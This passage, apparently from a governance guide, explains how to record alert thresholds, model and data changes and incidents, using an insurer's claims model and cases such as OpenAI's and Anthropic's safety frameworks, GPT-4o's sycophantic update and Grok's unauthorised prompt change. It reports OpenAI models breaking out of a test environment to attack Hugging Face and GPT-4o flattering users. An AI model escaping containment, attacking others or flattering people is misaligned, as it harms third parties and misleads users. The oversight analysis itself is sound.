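Suppose the low, middle and high bands of the insurer's scores held 50, 30 and 20 per cent of claims at the baseline, and now hold 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The low band contributes −0.10 × ln(0.8), or 0.022, the middle band contributes nothing, and the high band contributes 0.10 × ln(1.5), or 0.041, for a total of 0.063. Analysts customarily ignore totals below 0.1, investigate those between 0.1 and 0.25, and treat higher ones as a major shift. This total would not trigger an alert, even though the share of claims in the high band has grown by half.

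The formula is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which statisticians described in the 1940s and 1950s. The cut-offs are a rule of thumb from consumer credit scoring, where lenders compare this year's applicants with the people whose records they used to build a scorecard. Naeem Siddiqi's handbook *Credit Risk Scorecards* (2006) is a common reference for these cut-offs. In *Statistical properties of the population stability index* (2020), Bilal Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo objected that practitioners use them without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes. They showed that when nothing has changed, the index averages roughly (number of bands − 1) × (1/N + 1/M), where N and M are the sizes of the two samples.

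Under that formula, whether the insurer's index of 0.063 shows a real shift depends on how many claims are compared. If the insurer compares a week's 1,000 claims with a baseline of 2,000, chance alone produces an index of about 0.003, so 0.063 is certainly a real shift. If it compares the week's 50 water-damage claims with the 100 in the baseline, chance alone produces about 0.06, so 0.063 is no evidence of a shift.

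An analyst should ask whether chance explains a shift and then whether the shift is big enough to matter. A single cut-off of 0.1 answers neither question reliably. A statistical test alone is not enough either, because with enough data it would raise an alarm over a trivial shift. The customary cut-offs do measure the size of a shift, which is a reason to use them together with a test.

The index also depends on which data the analyst uses. On 17 August a member of staff changed the cut-off for water damage but not the model, so the scores did not change and an index calculated from them would not have changed either. An index calculated from the routes of all claims would have been about 0.005. For water-damage claims alone, where the share going to review rose from 20 to 80 per cent, it would have been about 1.7.

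### Control charts, running totals and too many measures

The practice of setting alerts three standard errors from the baseline comes from the control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised for telephone manufacturing in the 1920s. The analyst plots each week's reading around a centre line, here 92 per cent, with a limit on either side, here 87.9 and 96.1. The upper limit is worth keeping because a jump in accuracy to 97 per cent could mean that the model has improved or that the handlers have started to copy its answers. Many users of these charts also set alerts for runs, such as eight readings in a row below the centre line. If the model is stable, the chance of such a run in any given eight weeks is only 0.4 per cent.

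A cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, is better at catching small, lasting falls. Every week the analyst takes the shortfall from 92 per cent, subtracts an allowance of 1 point, and adds the result to a running total that is never allowed below zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 5. Readings of 90, 89.5, 90.5 and 89 per cent take the total to 1, 2.5, 3 and 5, so the alarm goes off in the fourth week, although every reading was above the three-standard-error threshold of 87.9 per cent. On average this method catches a fall to 90 per cent in about six weeks, half the time the three-standard-error alert takes, and false alarms are about as rare.

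The method relies heavily on an accurate baseline, though. If the model's true accuracy was 91 per cent all along, which the baseline's margin allows, the total drifts upwards by chance and the alarm goes off about twice a year even though the model has not got worse. Whoever investigates an alarm needs to know that an inaccurate baseline may have caused it.

Watching more measures brings back the false alarms. A 7 per cent false-alarm rate is tolerable for one measure, but with 20 independent measures at that rate, at least one will give a false alarm in about 77 per cent of weeks. To bring the overall rate back to 7 per cent, the insurer would have to cut each measure's rate to about 0.36 per cent, and each would then miss more real faults. Measures that overlap, such as water damage and the region with the old pipes, tend to go off together, which reduces the number of weeks with false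 alarms but makes a single fault look like several. A sensible compromise is to let a handful of measures trigger immediate alerts and leave the rest for a monthly review. The file should state how many measures the insurer watches, because one alarm among 20 measures is much weaker evidence of a fault than one alarm from the only measure watched.

### What goes in the threshold's file

By next spring, the insurer's file on its accuracy alert might look like this:

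| Date (2027) | Entry | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Alert set at 90% of 400 labelled claims. Should catch a fall to 88% in about nine weeks out of ten, for three or four false alarms a year | Head of claims analysis (owner) |
| 11 January | Action on a crossing: break down the errors by type of claim within two working days. If nobody has explained the crossing after five, restore the last approved cut-offs | Claims manager |
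| 8 February | Reading of 89.5%, first crossing | Analyst |
| 10 February | No action. Errors spread evenly across types, no change to settings in the period. Reopen if the next reading is also below 90% | Claims manager |
| 15 February | Reading of 91.5%, crossing closed | Analyst |
| 1 March | Alert moved from 90% to 89.7% because the sample falls to 300 claims. False alarms stay at 7% of weeks; the chance of catching a fall to 88% drops from 89% to 82% | Head of risk |

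People rarely forget to record the number, but entries like the one for 10 February are usually missing, because a manager who decides that an alert needs no action sees no need to write anything down. Six months later, nobody can tell that decision from an unopened alert email. NIST's *Manage*, part of the agency's advice on using its AI risk framework, lists accepting a risk as one possible response, alongside avoiding, reducing and transferring it. It recommends that organisations document how they decide what risk to tolerate, review those tolerances in the light of monitoring, and record the procedure for accepting a risk. Deciding not to act on a crossing means accepting a risk, at least until the next reading, so the record should show who decided and why.

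The entry on required action should also cover what happens if people can't decide. OpenAI adopted a strict rule for this in the summer of 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a likely breach of a critical security boundary now pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The insurer's five-day rule works the same way, but with a deadline suited to the slower pace of household claims. If a crossing turns out to be an incident, documentation continues in a separate record.

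### Do staff tune thresholds to avoid alerts?

The people who set a threshold are often the people an alert would embarrass. An analyst who lowers the insurer's alert threshold from 90 to 87.9 per cent removes almost all the false alarms and about half of the true ones, and can accurately describe the change as "reducing noise". An honest analyst might make the same change for that reason, so an auditor can't tell from the new threshold alone whether the motive was to reduce noise or to avoid embarrassment.

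It is better to let people change thresholds, under conditions that make it awkward to do so just to avoid alerts, than to freeze them. Freezing would stop the avoidance, but it would also keep bad thresholds in place, and staff who get a false alarm every other week will find their own way of ignoring it. Changes should be approved by someone whom the alerts don't embarrass, such as the head of risk in the March entry. The entry should give both error rates before and after the change, so that anyone who reads "reducing noise" can also see that the chance of catching a serious fall dropped from 89 to 48 per cent. Nobody should change a threshold while a crossing is open. For a quarter or so after a change, the insurer can keep calculating the old alert in the background, at no extra expense, to see which alarms the new value suppressed.

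These controls don't catch everything. Someone can set a lax threshold on the first day, leaving no change to log, and a reviewer can then challenge only the written reason for the value. Staff can also leave the threshold alone and influence the measured accuracy. Handlers who settle doubtful labels in the model's favour will raise it, which is one reason to have two handlers label each claim without seeing the model's route. A log of changes also deters nobody if nobody reads it. I expect the records to stop casual tuning and make deliberate tuning traceable to a person. That falls short of prevention, but it is much more than the insurer had in August.

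### Capability thresholds at frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to extra safeguards whether or not anything has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

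No single test measures such an ability, so developers use substitutes. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used three sets of hacking exercises with what it calls canary thresholds, and the model reached all three thresholds. In one set, which simulates attacks on whole networks, it completed 80 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI regards reaching all three thresholds as necessary but not sufficient for High capability, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It treated the model as High anyway because it couldn't rule it out.

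Two people can read a threshold written in words and disagree about whether a model has crossed it or what should follow, a problem that a figure such as 90 per cent avoids. Such disagreements became more serious in January 2026, when California's frontier AI law, SB 53, began requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's new AI safety law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The dispute concerned safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

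The framework's table lists the safeguards required for High cybersecurity capability, including misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. According to the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out many steps without human direction. The Midas Project relied on the safeguards column. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had always meant the autonomy condition to apply to the safeguards too. Since GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests, and internal experts agreed, OpenAI concluded that its framework didn't require the safeguards. It said it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text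 didn't look ambiguous to him.

The text favours the critics, though not completely. A separate table in the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and High capability in any tracked area. If the cybersecurity rule also applied only to autonomous models, it would add fairly little to this requirement. However, the doubt OpenAI raises predates the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's commentary on LessWrong from April 2025, read the rule as the Midas Project later did, but added the word "probably".

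OpenAI could have settled what the rule required by writing either "whether or not the model shows long-range autonomy" or "only if the model also passes the following test". Instead, it published its intended meaning in the system card for the model in question and said it would make the point clearer in future versions of the framework. In the insurer's file, that would count as changing the threshold while a crossing was still open. If OpenAI had issued a dated revision in January, critics could have called the new rule weak, but they couldn't have said that the company had failed to follow it.

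OpenAI conceded in the same system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy, so better drafting would not have settled whether the model had that ability. It also treated doubt differently for the two abilities. It counted the hacking threshold as crossed because it could not rule the ability out, but it counted the autonomy threshold as not crossed because it lacked evidence. There may be good reasons for the difference, but a framework should state in advance, for each threshold, whether doubt counts as crossing it.

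The problem came up again in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said the models appeared to meet the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed but saw room for dispute, because the definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough. However, that phrase appears in only one of the definition's two alternatives. The other covers a model that, given only a general goal, devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, so judging the severity of the flaws would not have been enough to determine whether the models were Critical.

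OpenAI's dated announcements that summer were more useful. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI described a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold on its largest planned run, while some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical. To check whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development, an auditor would also need the date OpenAI specified the Critical safeguards and the times each piece of work stopped and restarted.

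By then OpenAI had a second set of thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 and describes as the framework required by California law. The framework covers four risks. It has three tiers each for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported another complaint from the Midas Project, that OpenAI had released three models or previews since May without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. For hacking, OpenAI could have answered the complaint with one extra line, because the new framework's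 top tier has almost the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework. For loss of control, the Midas Project says the older framework contains no assessment. The new framework does give OpenAI some room, because OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of those for loss of control as exploratory. According to Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put the law into practice, it is still an open question for California how much detail such a framework needs.

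### Anthropic's pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The policy had tied levels of capability to levels of protection since 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protection in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from an on-off trigger to more flexible responses.

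Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company as saying that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also cited stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The new version of its policy puts more weight on published risk reports, with rules for external review. Many outside observers still saw a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some of them now consider developers' safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort without seriously disrupting its business plans.

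Anthropic's critics, unlike OpenAI's, could easily establish what the rule was. The old and new texts are both dated, and they show that the pause was in the policy on 23 February and gone the next day. They also show that the policy was never meant to be permanent, since the original commitments included updating it regularly. They don't settle whether a company that promises to stop at a threshold may rewrite the promise before reaching it. Supporters can say that Anthropic changed the policy openly and gave reasons, while critics can say that a promise to pause was valuable only if it held when pausing would hurt. I think the critics have the stronger point about the old commitment, even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would do no good.

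Anthropic could display its policy changes more clearly. Its public list of versions includes marked-up comparisons for several of the smaller revisions, but not for version 3.0. A marked-up text of a complete rewrite would be hard to follow, so a table showing what became of each old commitment would serve readers better. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July, so a statement that a model "complied with the policy" means little without a version number. The California law requires large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025). This amounts to a legal duty to keep the last kind of entry in the insurer's file, although developers can publish the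 explanation up to a month after the change.

To tell whether a developer moved a threshold because a model was about to cross it, someone has to compare the date of the change with the test results the developer had at the time, including unpublished ones. The developer's justification alone doesn't show this. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence, as of December 2025, that independent assurance covered developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks.

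## What should a record of a change to a model or its data contain?

When a reading crosses a threshold, the quickest way to find the cause is usually to look at what changed shortly before. Staff can do that only if their change records cover every part of the system that affects its behaviour, including the parts that someone else controls.

### What can change, and how to identify each version

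*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists four sources of trouble within an AI agent: its training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model, the user and any tools. It treats the tools and the information the agent finds as outside conditions. An operator needs a longer list, because it has to record changes before it knows which ones matter. The examples below cover the claims model and the language model that summarises customers' letters.

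| Component | A change the insurer might meet | What identifies the version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier retrains the claims model | Version number and file hash |
| Training data | The supplier adds claims from 2026 | Hash of a frozen copy, and the dates it covers |
| Input feeds | The claims form sends a field in a new format | Version of the format, plus a daily sample of values |
| Prompts | Someone shortens the instructions for summaries | Hash and full text |
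| Retrieval data | New policy wording joins the documents the model looks things up in | Hash of each dated copy |
| Tools | A postcode lookup starts to return flood zones | Version of the tool, and a log of its answers |
| Filters | A stricter filter removes medical details from letters | Version, rules and cut-offs |
| Sampling settings | Temperature rises from 0 to 0.7 | The values themselves |
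| Serving software | The supplier moves the model to new servers | Hash of the software package, and the type of chip |
| A vendor's hosted model | The vendor updates the model and keeps its name | A dated version name, if there is one, and regular test results |

A file hash is a string that a program calculates from the whole contents of a file. In practice, two different files never have the same hash. A version number is weaker evidence because a person has to remember to update it. The insurer also needs to keep the file, because changing one character alters the hash as completely as deleting a paragraph, so the hash doesn't show what changed. The running system should calculate the hash from what it has loaded and write it into each log entry, because the hash of a prompt in a shared folder doesn't show which prompt was in use.

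A language model may give different answers to the same prompt even when every component is kept at the same version. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, and got 80 different answers. The server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chips round their sums. When the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the rounding, all 1,000 answers matched. An insurer that reruns one letter and gets a different summary therefore can't conclude that somebody changed something.

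### When the vendor controls the model

The insurer can't hash a model that it reaches only over the internet. Many vendors offer a general name, which points to the newest version, and a dated name, which is supposed to keep pointing to the same version. The dated name is the better choice, but the insurer has to trust the vendor not to change the model behind it, and the name doesn't cover the serving software. In August 2025, for example, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made answers worse without any change of model name.

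In the best-known early study of such shifts, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84 per cent of the time and the June version 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Both versions had dated names, but customers who used the general name moved from one to the other automatically.

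Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less able. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the first version of the study had used only prime numbers, so a model that had only switched its usual guess would appear to have become much worse. (The researchers later added composite numbers.) The June model had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stops a program from running even when the code is correct. The objection is a good one, but the change still matters to an operator, because software that expects bare code will break on the formatting marks whatever the model's ability.

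In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin looked for unannounced changes in 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. They compared each service's answers with answers from their own copies of the models, and tested whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source. For 11 of the services, the answers failed this test. The test doesn't identify the cause, which might be compression to save money, a changed setting or a bug. It needs only about ten answers per prompt, but its median detection rate in trials on deliberately altered models was 77 per cent, so a pass doesn't prove that a model is unchanged. It also needs a trusted copy for comparison, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

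A customer can check for changes to a vendor's model by comparing it with its own past behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Timothée Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly requested a single word or word fragment, along with the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives, and averaged those probabilities. They could detect a single step of extra training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method works only where the vendor reveals the probabilities, and it is so sensitive that it will also flag changes that make no difference to anyone.

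The insurer can therefore use a small daily check to decide when to run its full test. It could send the same few requests every morning and repeat the full test on 200 letters whenever the answers change. The change record would then give the date of the change, the test results, and the words "cause unknown, vendor asked". The contract should oblige the vendor to answer. For the claims model, the weekly replay of labelled claims already serves as this check, since even one claim routed differently means that something has changed.

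### The entry for 3 March

Suppose that on 3 March 2027 the insurer changes the currency field on its claims form. The old form sent amounts in pounds, such as 1850.00. The new form sends the same amount in pence, as 185000, with a separate currency code. The model was trained on amounts in pounds, so the insurer adds a step that divides the new amounts by 100 before they reach the model.

| Field | The insurer's entry |
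|---|---|
| Number and time | Change 58, 3 March 2027, 09:00 |
| What changes | "Amount claimed" goes from pounds to pence, with a currency code |
| Reason | The new payment system will accept only this format from 1 April |
| Affected components | Online claims form, conversion step, payment system |
| Versions | Form 11 becomes form 12; conversion step 1.0 is new; claims model 4.2 and cut-off table 17 keep the same hashes |
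| Results before and after | 2,000 labelled claims: 1,840 correct routes before, 1,840 after. 200 test claims typed into the new form: correct amount reached the model for all 200 |
| Approver | Claims manager, 2 March, having seen both results; requested by the head of payments |
| Conditions | Stop if any amount reaching the model differs from what the customer typed. No other change to the form before 17 March |
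| Rollout | First 100 online claims, with an analyst checking each amount; then all |
| Way back | Restore form 11 and remove the conversion step together; correct the stored amounts. Rehearsed on 1 March in 20 minutes |

The reason for the change has to be specific enough for a reader to question. "System improvement" could describe any change. This entry mentions the payment system, so the manager could have asked why the insurer didn't convert the amounts on their way to that system instead of changing the form and the model.

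The first test result is almost worthless here, because the labelled claims already hold their amounts in pounds and the replay feeds them straight to the model without passing through the form. The model would still get 1,840 right if someone had forgotten the conversion step. The 200 typed claims are far better evidence, though there are only a tenth as many, because they follow the same route as customers' claims. An entry should always describe the route its test claims took, since an approver who sees two rows of good numbers will otherwise be more impressed by the larger sample.

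The serious mistake is that the list of affected components omits the screen where staff enter telephone claims. The screen uses the same currency field, so it now sends pence too, but its claims bypass the conversion step. A claim for £1,850 therefore reaches the model as £185,000. Nobody tested the screen because it wasn't listed, and the resulting delays to telephone claims become an incident. The team could have avoided this by searching for every program that writes to the field instead of relying on memory.

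The record should also list the systems that use the model's output. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set the alarm limits on the ward. A routine update makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may get worse because the hospital validated them on the old scores. The alarm system's own change record would contain no entry for the update.

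A staged rollout catches only some kinds of fault. If the conversion failed for every online claim, the analyst would see it at once. A fault that affects one claim in 100 could easily not appear in the first 100 claims. The analyst would not find the telephone fault however many claims they checked, because the trial includes only online ones. The two-week freeze on other changes to the form is meant to narrow down the possible causes if something goes wrong.

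Reversing the change can be dangerous too. If someone restores the old form but leaves the conversion step running, a claim for £1,850 becomes one for £18.50, and the model may well pay it without review. Restoring the software doesn't undo decisions already made, so staff would have to list the claims that arrived between the change and its reversal and route them again.

### Which changes need fresh approval

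ITIL, a widely used framework for running IT services, sorts changes into three kinds: standard changes, which managers approve once as a type; normal changes, which need individual approval; and emergency changes. Classifying a given change is hard, and the size of the edit is a poor guide. The insurer's August change altered one number, and Anthropic's trouble with Claude Code came partly from one line added to a prompt.

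The effect on decisions is a better guide to which changes need individual approval. The insurer could replay its 2,000 labelled claims before each change and require individual approval if the change would reroute more than 1 per cent of all claims or more than 5 per cent of any type. The August cut-off would have rerouted 60 of the 100 water-damage claims, which is 3 per cent of all claims and 60 per cent of that type, so it would have exceeded both limits.

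The comparison should be with the last version that a manager individually approved. Otherwise twelve changes that each move five water-damage claims can add up to a change as large as the August one without anyone having to sign. The rule also needs an exception for changes that the replay can't detect, such as the new currency field. Any change to an input, or to what the insurer uses the model for, should go to a manager whatever the replay shows.

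An emergency change can't wait for the usual tests and approval. If fraudsters submit dozens of false claims on a Saturday morning, the analyst on call may have to lower a cut-off within the hour. The analyst should still get one colleague's agreement by telephone and record the old and new values, the time and why the change couldn't wait. On Monday the manager reviews the same test results that an ordinary change would need, then approves or reverses the change. The entry should show that approval came two days after the change, because a backdated signature would make it useless as evidence. Setting the change to expire automatically on Monday evening also helps, since a temporary setting otherwise stays in place simply because removing it takes effort. If half of all changes are emergencies, either the normal procedure is too slow or staff are using emergency changes to avoid it.

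### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal procedure for approving changes in advance. Makers of medical devices must generally submit a device for review again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that improves with every retraining. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how makers can instead have planned changes reviewed along with the original device. In a webinar on the guidance, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff stressed that such plans are optional and should contain only a limited number of specific changes.

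A plan has three parts. The description of modifications sets out each planned change, the performance it should reach, and whether it will be made automatically or manually. The modification protocol explains how the maker will gather data, retrain, test against criteria fixed in advance, and deliver the update. FDA's suggested questions for the protocol include whether the maker will have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

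One of the agency's invented examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a stated margin of the original device's. Because the comparison is always with the original, small losses can't build up from one update to the next. In one version, the retrained model meets both conditions, so the maker documents the change and releases it without a new submission. In another, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this. Although the device has apparently become more useful, the maker has to go back to the agency because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

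The record should include the test method as well as the result. In another of FDA's examples, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) says the protocol should also state that the maker will record the failure and abandon the change if it fails its tests and the failure can't be resolved. If the maker can resolve the failure, it may test again. That seems reasonable, but repeated testing makes a bad update more likely to pass by chance. If a bad update has a 5 per cent chance of passing each independent test, it has a 23 per cent chance of passing at least one of five, so the record should include every attempt.

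The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, updated it under one of these plans, which the agency had authorised with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the original targets on patients whose data had not been used to train it, and to perform no worse than the previous version across subgroups.

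Few makers have adopted such plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4 per cent) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the agency authorised from 2023 to 2025. Public documents for 72 per cent of the plans mentioned all three parts and a way of notifying users. The researchers call the low uptake a missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Timing probably explains some of it, because the agency published its final guidance only in December 2024, two-thirds of the way through the period. Some makers may also not be planning significant changes.

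### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's AI Act has a comparable test for high-risk systems. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* compares this exception with the American plans and notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance definition has to be.

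Schnurr tests the wording on the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance data and adds analysis of video recordings. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the system to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist on a settings page the vendor provides. It is also less clear if the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one. The answer in each case depends largely on whether the change was anticipated in the first assessment.

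Lowering the shortlist cut-off is much like what the insurer did in August. The test probably doesn't apply to the insurer's model, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing in life and health insurance but not routing household claims. For a deployer whose system is on the list, it matters whether such a change is a substantial modification, because whoever makes one takes on the duties of a provider.

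The two regimes give providers different incentives. An FDA reviewer can reject a vague list of planned changes before the device goes on sale. For most of the uses on the EU's list, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and Schnurr observes that it can choose how broadly to define the scope. A provider that defines the scope to cover almost every change will rarely have to repeat its assessment. A market surveillance authority could challenge the description later, but only after the changes have affected people. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question in June 2026. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027.

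### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

OpenAI had run automated evaluations of the model's ability, behaviour and safety, asked experts to talk to it, and given the update to a small share of users to compare it with the old version. The evaluations looked good and the users liked the update, but some of the experts thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and user test results than to the experts' impression.

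None of the tests before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The trial with users was also badly suited to finding the fault, because it measured success partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added the same ratings to the signals that the model learned from, and OpenAI believes that they can favour agreeable answers. A model that had learned to give such answers would therefore have done well in the trial.

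The update combined several changes, including the new rating signal, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early analysis, OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. The FDA's impact assessment requires makers to consider this kind of combined effect. As Ezell and colleagues note, the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI. This suggests that even a complete list of the individual changes wouldn't have been enough to predict the problem.

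OpenAI approved the release without a before-and-after result for sycophancy or a rule on who could stop a release over a concern that no test had measured. If the change record had included a field for unresolved objections, someone would have had to answer the experts in writing. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests and promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

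The rollback worked well by comparison. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt as an emergency measure. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, taking about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI gave customers less information to work with. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little about the changes. A company that relied on ChatGPT that weekend could have noticed a change in tone and found nothing from OpenAI to explain it.

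### The unauthorised change to Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok then began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

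xAI mentioned no test of the new prompt, and since the change skipped the company's review, there may well have been none. The missing item was approval. xAI had a procedure for reviewing changes to prompts, but its systems evidently let an employee put one into use without it. In an auditor's terms the control existed on paper and was badly designed, because it depended on people choosing to follow it. A stronger design would have the software refuse any prompt whose hash doesn't match an approved entry.

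The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident, in February. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote then that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help. After the second incident, xAI promised to add checks to prevent unreviewed changes, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The company didn't reveal who had made the second change, its exact wording or how it had got past review, so outsiders can't judge whether the new checks would have stopped it.

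The published prompts soon proved an incomplete record. In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, which xAI traced to a software update that had brought back old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One instruction xAI quoted told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this sentence was missing from the prompt history on GitHub, which xAI updated by hand. He recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use. Automatic updates might still have missed the July fault if, as xAI's explanation suggests, the instructions came from other code and not from the prompt file. To record the exact text Grok received, xAI would have to log the whole prompt after its software assembled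 it.

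## What should be recorded when an incident occurs and is escalated?

Change 58 introduced a new currency format on 3 March 2027. This caused telephone claims to reach the insurer's model at 100 times their value, and the model sent nearly all of them to manual review. An incident record should let someone who was not there follow such an event from the first sign of trouble to the check that the remedy worked. It should also record what people believed at each stage, including their mistakes, because without this a reader who knows the cause can't fairly judge what those people should have noticed.

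### The insurer's incident file

The insurer takes about 20 telephone claims each working day. The model normally sends four of them to review, but after the change it sent 19.

| Time (2027) | Stage | Entry | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March, 09:20 | First signal | Email of Sunday 7 March, 19:40: telephone claim of 3 March still unpaid. No action, claim is in the review queue | Complaints handler |
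| 10 March, 08:00 | Detection | 65% of last week's telephone claims went to review; limit 32% | Automated alert |
| 10 March, 11:30 | Triage, severity | Genuine: online claims are normal. Low severity: short delays, no wrong payments | Analyst |
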